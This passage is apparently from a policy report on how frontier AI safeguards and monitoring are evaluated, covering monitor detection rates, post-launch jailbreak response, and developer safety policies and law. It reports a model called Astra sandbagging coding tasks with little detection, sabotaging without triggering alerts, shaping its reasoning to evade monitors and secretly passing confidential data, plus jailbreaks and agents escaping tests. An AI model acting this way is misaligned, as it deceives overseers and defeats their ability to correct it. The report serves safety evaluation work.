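| Deliberately do badly on coding tasks and hide it | Reasoning and actions, with the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor | Caught 2.1% |

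The monitors did well when the actions were plainly harmful or when the task required a lot of written reasoning. They did badly at detecting deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. This makes a low score on a capability test harder to trust.

The sabotage test also shows that detection depends on the monitor's sensitivity. The very sensitive monitor noticed almost everything, but a monitor that raises too many false alarms is impractical in daily use. In OpenAI's production system, the most urgent alerts page the security team, and Astra sometimes completed its sabotage without triggering one of these alerts.

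In most of these tests, OpenAI had told Astra to hide what it was doing, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. A more worrying result came when OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. A monitor that saw only the reasoning had caught every attack without that mention, but caught substantially fewer with it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

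Part of the decline seems to come from greater capability. AISI measured how hard a math problem each model could solve without writing out any reasoning, judging difficulty by how long people take. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take about 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

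Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. It followed instructions about the reasoning's form or content in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI is still investigating why. AISI concluded that these abilities could let Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so or make any claim about how well monitoring works overall.

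In tests where OpenAI didn't try to make the models evade monitoring, Astra's actions and final answers alone revealed more than Sol's. In a few tests, Astra was more open about what had influenced its answer. In another, both models followed instructions to secretly pass on confidential figures, and Astra was worse at hiding it. Astra was still generally harder to monitor when the monitor could see both reasoning and actions.

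### How much credit monitoring deserves

OpenAI gives the monitor for external use of Astra both the model's reasoning and its actions, which is the stronger arrangement in these tests. But the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also doesn't apply the monitor to one of its APIs, and for some requests on another, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the work.

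A risk estimate therefore needs more than a detection rate. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of an agent's work, recognizes 90% of the serious oversteps there, and stops 60% of those before they cause damage. It prevents

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 51%

of the harm, if all the oversteps are equally damaging. These numbers are invented, but they show how a monitor with 90% detection could prevent only about half of the damage. An evaluator can multiply them only if each one comes from tests of the same model and the same kind of action. With the 2.1% detection rate from the coding test, the monitor would prevent about 1%.

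Monitoring deserves substantial credit against conspicuous actions, such as an attack on an outside server, if the monitor sees those actions and an alert stops the work quickly. Evaluators should currently give it almost no credit against deliberate underperformance. Subtle sabotage falls somewhere in between, and the developer would have to retest monitoring against it with each new model.

Outside evaluators may have less information for monitoring than the developer does. AISI plans to monitor its cyber tests partly by reading summaries of the models' reasoning. When it tested Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs. An evaluator in that position would have to rely more on network limits and on watching the agent's actions.

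OpenAI considers the model's alignment its main protection against unauthorized actions and monitoring an additional layer. That makes tests of the model's restraint more important, but Astra often recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehavior. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It didn't specify a number for that limit when it released Astra, so outsiders can't yet tell how close Astra is to it.

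## How does an evaluation stay useful when safeguards change?

An evaluation describes a model and its safeguards as they were when tested. Afterwards, the developer retrains classifiers, admits new customers and releases new models, while outsiders look for jailbreaks. Each change makes some results out of date but leaves others usable, so an evaluator rarely has to repeat every test.

| Change | Results that no longer hold | Results that usually still hold |
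|---|---|---|
| The developer loosens a classifier to reduce wrongful refusals | Evasion time for the subjects it covers | Capability |
| New customers get access | Coverage, the chance of entering each route, the number of likely attempts | Capability, evasion time on the old routes |
| The model gets a new tool | Capability, evasion time, how often the model oversteps | Tests of identity checks |
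| Someone publishes a jailbreak | Evasion time wherever the jailbreak works | Capability |
| A stronger model replaces the old one | Capability, refusals, monitoring | Tests of identity checks |
| Other tools improve | The chance of success without the model | Capability, evasion time |

Safeguards can change within months of a model's launch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, almost all biology questions were blocked, and a weaker model answered them instead. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. The company checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how well it resists people trying to get past it.

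Any evasion time from June therefore applies to a biology classifier that Anthropic no longer uses. The new one may be better at recognizing harmless questions, so it isn't necessarily easier to evade. But a wide safety margin also protects against jailbreaks. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks only get answers to requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. With a smaller margin, the same jailbreak might get answers to more harmful requests.

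The fallback model can change too. In June, Fable 5's blocked cyber requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, while the August announcement names Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. An evaluator has to check which model answers blocked requests to know how much help a blocked user still gets.

A new model can also invalidate earlier safeguard results, even when the safeguards seem unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes, which read a model's activations, typically need retraining for each model version. So a developer may describe two models' safeguards in the same words even though the second model has a new probe that nobody has attacked yet.

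### Results with conditions attached

A verdict such as "acceptable with current safeguards" is little use once the safeguards change, because it doesn't show how much weakening the developer can tolerate. A more durable record would list the model's capability without safeguards, the measured strength of each safeguard, and the minimum overall safeguard strength at which the risk stays acceptable.

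In the invented uplift example, 100 people a year attempt a harmful project. About 0.27 succeed without AI and 1.36 with the unprotected model. Suppose the developer accepts at most 0.3 extra successes a year. The total can then be no more than 0.57, so the safeguards must multiply the time needed by at least

1.36 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 2.4.

If a new model doubles the unprotected success rate, the minimum becomes

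2.72 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 4.8.

Safeguards that triple the time are good enough for the old model, but with the new one they would allow about 0.63 extra successes, more than twice the limit. The developer can work this out as soon as it has the new capability results. The developer still has to test whether the safeguards slow people down as much on the new model as on the old one.

Red teams measure evasion time in hours, so the developer needs to convert the multiplier into hours. In the example, each request to the unprotected model takes a person four hours of the working week. To reach the minimum, the safeguards have to add between five and six hours per request for the old model and about 15 for the new one. Doubling the model's success rate nearly triples the evasion time required.

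The minimum can also change while the model and its safeguards stay the same:

| Situation | Minimum slowdown | Is a threefold slowdown enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.4 times | Yes |
| The model's availability leads 50 more people a year to try | 3.6 times | No |
| A new model doubles the unprotected success rate | 4.8 times | No |
| Other tools double the success rate without the model | 1.6 times | Yes |

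The last row gives a reason not to track uplift alone. When other tools improve, the developer's model adds less, so weaker safeguards can meet the same limit. But the total successes allowed under that limit rise from 0.57 to 0.84 a year, so a developer that tracked only uplift would relax its safeguards as the total danger increased.

Those other tools include competitors' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and that breaking Grok's safeguards on its weakest subject cost $24. If the baseline includes one company's weakly safeguarded model, every other company can more easily call its own safeguards sufficient.

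A developer that records a separate result for each safeguard can replace just one when it changes a classifier. But it can't calculate the new overall strength by multiplying the individual results, because safeguards often fail on the same requests. In the example, the slowdown can fall by only a fifth, from 3 to 2.4. If a change might reduce it that much, the developer needs to test the whole system again.

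### Testing before and after launch

Clymer and colleagues build continued testing into their safety case through three policies. The first policy requires the developer to test capability and safeguards before launch and to release the model only if the estimated risk is below its limit.

The second policy is to keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available. After launch, far more people look for jailbreaks than any red team could employ, and someone who means no harm may publish one that others misuse. The testers may therefore spend months searching for them.

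Under the third policy, if an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the limit, the developer must correct the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. They also suggest that developers practise their response before launch, since staff who have never tried to meet the deadline may miss it.

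The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarizes the work, points out that this gives a developer a continuous signal of risk during deployment. A bug bounty could supply part of that signal.

The policies depend on the developer keeping its safeguards in place or improving them, and the main evidence that it will do so is its own commitment. Anthropic's biology update shows that a developer can have good reasons to loosen a safeguard. It makes sense to extend the first policy to planned loosening, so that the developer tests the new version before customers get it, as it would before a launch.

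### If every safeguard fails at once

Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure to check whether a month is fast enough. In the simulation, people begin harmful projects at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears that stops the safeguards from working for everyone.

People who are partway through keep their progress. For each of them, the simulation finds the point on the unprotected model's success curve that matches their current chance of success, and their chance then rises along that curve. The researchers run the simulation many times and average each day's risk across runs, expressed as a yearly rate.

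In their example, the risk levels off some months after launch, climbs when the jailbreak appears and levels off again at a higher rate. It crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak. A developer that restricts access within one month would therefore act in time, even if it never repaired the safeguards.

The simulation makes three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the model is as helpful as the unprotected version.
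- How fast a person's chance of success grows depends only on their current chance and on the model they are using.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start.

The first assumption would be cautious if jailbreaks made a model's answers much worse, as they did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models keep their capabilities when jailbroken. The jailbreaks it used included some from work with UK and US government testers. For the strongest models, this assumption may therefore leave little margin of safety.

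The other two assumptions could make the three-month estimate too long. Someone who has been stuck for weeks on a few blocked questions might catch up quickly once the model answers them. News of a jailbreak could also attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. However, the published pseudo-code appears to count the progress people made before the jailbreak twice. If the simulation did the same, it overstated the risk, and the real delay would be longer.

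Three months is also the result of one set of inputs. In the invented example, a similar calculation gives less than two weeks. With a threefold slowdown, uplift starts at 0.18. After the jailbreak, each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's chance of success instead of 0.033. People whose attempts end two weeks later have each had two unprotected weeks, which adds

100 × 2 × 0.067% ≈ 0.13

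successes a year. Uplift is then running at 0.31 a year, already over the limit of 0.3. With a limit of 0.6, crossing it would take about ten weeks. The time available depends heavily on how far below its limit the developer was when the safeguards failed.

Whether a response is fast enough also depends on what the limit measures. In the example, about 26 people are working on the project at any time. One month without safeguards adds 26 × 4.3 × 0.067% ≈ 0.075 expected successes, which brings the year's uplift to about 0.26. A one-month response would therefore break a limit on the rate at any moment but satisfy a limit on the yearly total. A developer should state which kind of limit it uses before it promises a response time.

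No choice of limit helps if a jailbreak lets someone cause severe harm within days. Clymer and colleagues say a one-month response is too slow in that case. Some cyberattacks may be that fast, particularly if an AI agent does most of the work. When harm is this fast, repairing the safeguards protects only against later attempts, so the safety case has to rest on safeguards that block the first one.

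### What developers do after launch

Several of these practices already exist. Outside researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through a program on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a 24-hour rapid-response program for new findings about its models, including Astra.

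OpenAI also runs regression tests, which repeat all the jailbreaks it found in earlier testing to check that its safeguards still stop them. These tests can show that a later update has undone a fix, but they can't reveal new methods. They are still worthwhile because old methods often work against some systems. Every weakness behind the AI Security Leaderboard's results belonged to a known type of attack that already had a defence.

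A jailbreak may undermine only some of an evaluation's results. In June 2026, SecurityWeek covered a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the researcher had bypassed the model's conversational refusals but not its separate classifiers, which provide its strongest protection. If that is right, the finding weakens the results for refusal training but not those for the classifiers.

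To help sort such reports, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with its partners. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it.

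A jailbreak that gives no advantage over existing tools scores 0 overall, however easy it is to use. For other jailbreaks, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

Severity ratings can become outdated, so each one needs a date. A rating falls when other tools catch up, as in Anthropic's example of the Log4Shell flaw. It can also rise with no change to the model, because a technique gets the lowest discoverability score while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and the highest once it is published.

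Developers can also monitor how safeguards perform in use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking the accuracy of detection, the complexity of attacks and how often the system blocks malicious requests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends comparing any success rate for refusals that a safety case assumes with the actual rate after deployment. It also recommends identifying conditions that would require updating the safety case.

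The actual miss rate is hard to observe, because the harmful requests that matter most are the ones nobody noticed. A fixed set of test requests can give a partial estimate. Suppose a developer sends the same kinds of test request through its live system each week, 200 in all, and expects the safeguards to miss 5%. Ten misses would be normal, but twenty or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time and should prompt an investigation. These weekly tests would quickly reveal a broken classifier, but not a kind of jailbreak missing from the set.

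Researchers disagree about how much change should trigger a new evaluation. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests how the rules of a deployment affect groups of AI agents, calls for new certification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule. It argues that the test procedure transfers to a new deployment but the numbers don't. This requirement is safe for a system that seldom changes, but Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks and so could never finish a full evaluation between updates.

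A workable compromise is to run quick automated tests after every change and save the human red team for changes that could bring the safeguards below the minimum strength. The developer would need to set that rule in advance. Otherwise, staff who want to ship an update will decide whether it is large enough to need the red team.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes many safety cases for AI alignment for justifying only a single decision to deploy, whereas safety engineers in other fields expect evidence of careful decisions before and throughout a system's life. The same criticism applies to a safety case for misuse that stops at launch. If the developer later narrowed a classifier, for example, a complete case would also record why, what the developer tested first and who approved the change.

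### How quickly real safeguards have changed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique.

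The suspension and repair took less than three weeks, within the month that Clymer and colleagues assume. But Anthropic acted under a government order and regarded the bypass as minor, so the episode doesn't show how quickly the company would restrict a model because of its own risk estimate.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that the new classifier also rejects harmless programming requests more often, and that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account gives no evasion times for either version.

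Within two months of launch, Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's cyber safeguards and loosened its biology safeguards. By August, a single rating of the product from June would have overstated the cyber risk and understated the biology risk.

OpenAI also planned to adjust Astra's safeguards after launch. It expected them to cause more friction at first than it intends in the long run, and said it would keep calibrating them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If developers commonly start with strict safeguards and relax them later, tests at launch will tend to overstate how strong the safeguards are later in a model's deployment.

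The best-known evidence that safeguards are improving is the 40-fold rise in jailbreak time that the UK government reported between one model generation and the next. It shows that developers can build much stronger safeguards, but not that a deployed model's safeguards get stronger with time. Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. Safeguards that took seven hours to evade when tested could therefore take less time later, even if the developer doesn't change them.

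The developer could separate these effects by repeating one test. If the same red team tried every month to get the same model to answer comparable requests, a falling evasion time would show that attackers were learning faster than the developer was making repairs. The developer would have to add new testers from time to time, since the original ones would also get better with practice.

### Do safeguard tests outlast capability tests?

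The Frontier Model Forum suggests that safeguard assessments may stay useful longer than capability benchmarks, because models eventually score so high on a benchmark that it can no longer distinguish them. It also warns that safeguards can become less effective as attackers develop new techniques, and tells developers to keep monitoring the safeguards.

Capability benchmarks quickly become less useful as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't measure further improvement.

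The Forum's two statements are compatible if the first is about the test and the second is about its results. A red-team exercise can stay difficult for years because the testers bring new methods each time, but the evasion time it measures may be wrong the day after someone publishes a jailbreak. A capability benchmark, by contrast, stops being useful before its results do. If a model can write a working exploit today, it will still be able to next year. A low score is less durable, since better tools or prompting may raise it.

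Even the claim about the test holds only if the testers adapt. A fixed list of jailbreak requests can saturate just as a benchmark does. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra, leaving much less room for the next model to improve. Such a list remains useful for regression tests, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

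A developer could keep a result showing high capability on file for as long as it offers that model, and put an expiry date on every safeguard result. The date should be earliest where a single successful jailbreak would be enough to cause severe harm.

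## What do developers' policies and the law require?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish policies for models with dangerous capabilities. Under each policy, the company can still deploy a model that reaches a capability threshold, depending on a judgment about the remaining risk. The policies differ mainly in who makes that judgment and how much evidence it needs.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented ones. The rating describes what a model can do, and release depends on its safeguards. When OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it stated that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For models at the Critical level, OpenAI also needs stronger safeguards during development.

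Under the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after mitigations and promised not to release any model that scored above "medium". Fortune (2025) reported that the new version lets the company release high-risk models if it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not quantify "sufficiently." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the framework sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so commits the company to little. A red team that found no jailbreak in 100 hours could support the same verdict as one that found none in 10,000 hours.

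The capability threshold still had practical effects. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the Astra model. Without waiting for a firm result, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

But the rating doesn't predict how widely OpenAI will offer a model. GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical. GPT-6.2 is on general sale, but CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that only a small group of vetted customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. OpenAI held back a third model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

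Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. In November, OpenAI described a safety review before each stage of research, internal use and release, to determine whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". The same model could therefore pass for one group of users but not another.

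### Anthropic

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its protections kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy originally matched each capability level with required mitigations, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

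Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

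One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own plan lists safeguards, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The industry recommendation is instead that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. This is close to a limit on uplift with the safeguards on. A company could have every safeguard on Anthropic's list and still not know how much uplift remains.

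Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic analyzes "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" and explains whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no maximum for this risk, so Anthropic could accept a large one if it thought the benefits were large enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

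Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report with each release. If it launches a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

The policy's explicit promises to delay a model apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so they don't cover a model that crosses only the weapons thresholds. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If its competitors can all make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

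Anthropic can still delay in other cases, and it has. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported in November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. But outsiders can't count on voluntary delays when they estimate the risk of the next model. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Nathan Calvin's objections to the company, which include the loss of its old commitment to slow down or stop.

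### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates capability from residual risk most clearly. The company treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability thresholds, and otherwise releases it "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". A model that reaches one of the main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, also needs a safety case. Version 3.1, published in April, added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm.

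The assessment of residual risk can take several things into account:

- how well the safeguards work, and how likely people are to get around them
- how large and how public the deployment is
- what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them
- how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

For misuse, Google DeepMind applies this check only to releases outside Google, because it considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. For risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models, it also reviews high-risk internal uses. This distinction seems sensible after the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test and involved no malicious employee.

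The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and doesn't identify who decides that a risk is acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

| Company | Effect of reaching a capability threshold | Condition for release | Who decides |
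|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards become mandatory, at the Critical level during development too | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | The company, with oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic | Planned protections apply, and Anthropic compares them with its industry recommendations | Benefits justify the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
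| Google DeepMind | A residual risk assessment, and at the main thresholds a safety case | Residual risk is acceptable | An internal governance function |

### When a competitor's model is worse

All three companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind reasons that if other models are equally capable and have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk.

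The reasoning is sound for one release at a time, but it can fail when several companies use it. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and each attacker uses whichever is easier to misuse. Attackers succeed 5% of the time with company A's model and 40% of the time with company B's. If A loosens its safeguards until attackers would succeed 30% of the time, they will still use B's model, so A can truthfully report that it has added no risk.

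Now suppose B improves its safeguards until its rate is 5%. Attackers move to A and succeed 30% of the time. B's work has reduced attackers' success rate by 10 percentage points, instead of the 35 it would have been if A had left its safeguards alone. A developer whose argument relies on a competitor's weakness therefore needs to reassess that argument whenever the competitor changes its safeguards.

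Anthropic puts the most conditions on this argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk others already pose. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

### European and American law

These policies are voluntary, but GovAI notes that frameworks like them served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

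The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose final safety and security chapter appeared in July 2025. Developers that sign the chapter define risk tiers by capability and can add estimates of risk to them. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

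The Code calls for evidence on the model and its mitigations. Evaluators must test whether the mitigations work as planned and whether someone could get around them. They should also have adequate access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories generally have to involve independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories must update their report to the EU's AI Office if their reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, and generally every six months for their most capable models.

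The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to add mitigations or to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies over general-purpose models, including for refusing access.

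Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, checks before deployment that those mitigations are adequate, and uses third parties to assess them. The developer chooses the thresholds and the acceptable level of risk, and the law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

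Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. According to thezvi, Calvin objects that the compliance framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding rules on internal deployment. An evaluator who wants to know what a regulator could enforce should read the compliance framework. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would, if passed, override significant parts of state rules.

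### What outside evaluators need, and what they get

A right to test a model is useful only if testers get the version their test requires. The table compares the access each kind of test needs with the access outsiders had in 2026.

| Subject of the test | Access needed | Access in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for misuse | A version without refusals or classifiers, good tools and enough runs | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio tested models with classifiers off, which can leave trained refusals in place |
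| Safeguards | The complete product, plenty of time, and a view of which layer blocked each request | Four private organizations had such a view for Astra, but OpenAI didn't publish how long they spent |
| Unauthorized actions | A realistic environment and full records of the model's reasoning and actions | Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from AISI's long cyber runs |
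| Residual risk | All of these results, plus records of coverage, exemptions and response times | METR assessed Anthropic's models and safety practices in autumn 2026 |

Outsiders often get part of what they need. The largest gap is in the last row, because residual risk depends on internal records that a tester can't obtain by using the model.

Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers of its Risk Reports can't have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, have 30 days to comment, and may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. The policy entitles reviewers to the report and some answers to their questions,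 but not to access to the model or its logs, so they could find a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning more easily than one in its measurements.

In October, Anthropic went beyond this minimum by agreeing to METR's assessment. METR published findings the next month. According to thezvi, METR questioned the Risk Report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

Testing models with fewer safeguards also requires more secure facilities. After agents escaped from several tests in the summer, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside organizations that run its riskier evaluations. The precaution is reasonable, but small non-profits may struggle to afford the controls, which could leave the most revealing tests to governments and a few well-funded companies.

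### Should capability or residual risk decide?

The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in its members' cyber policies. They track risk more closely than limits on computing power do, and they are easier to measure than risk itself. Under a simple rule based on capability alone, a model that can build a working attack on a protected system would cross the threshold, whatever its developer believes about its classifiers. That result would still hold if the model were jailbroken or stolen.

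Companies have more room to argue about capability than this suggests. The Forum points out that many thresholds depend on words without precise definitions, such as "significant" or "meaningful". The same label can also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, while OpenAI requires that the model can attack well-protected systems largely by itself. One model could therefore be Critical under Microsoft's policy and only High under OpenAI's.

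Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026. Two weeks later, it released Mythos 5 and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. That may be right, but a threshold is more convincing if it was set well before the model it applies to.

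The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. One way to cross it is for AI to progress twice as fast as it ever did without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow progress enough to keep its overall pace constant. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Under the July wording, that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether progress has crossed the threshold, because the current pace must also be compared with past progress.

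Under a rule based only on capability, OpenAI couldn't have offered Astra to anyone, including the people who fix software flaws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the potential for misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. A threshold on residual risk takes both into account and is closer to the harm the policy is meant to prevent.

It is also much harder to verify. An outsider can rerun a capability test but can't observe how many people will attempt an attack. In the earlier uplift example, varying that number within a plausible range changed the estimate by a factor of 100, and a company under pressure to release can choose the favorable end of such a range. Capability rules create a similar temptation, since a company can keep its model's score low by putting little effort into the test, but outsiders with a good version of the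 model have a fair chance of noticing.

It is therefore reasonable to use capability to trigger duties and residual risk to decide on release. The weak point is the release decision, because the company can interpret "acceptable" and "sufficient" to suit its needs. A policy could fix this by stating in advance how much safeguard evidence each capability level requires. For instance, it might require that independent experts find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing a model rated High in biology. Outsiders could then check whether the company had met its own standard, and they would notice if it lowered the number of hours shortly before a release. The number would still be partly arbitrary, and passing the test wouldn't prove that the model was safe.
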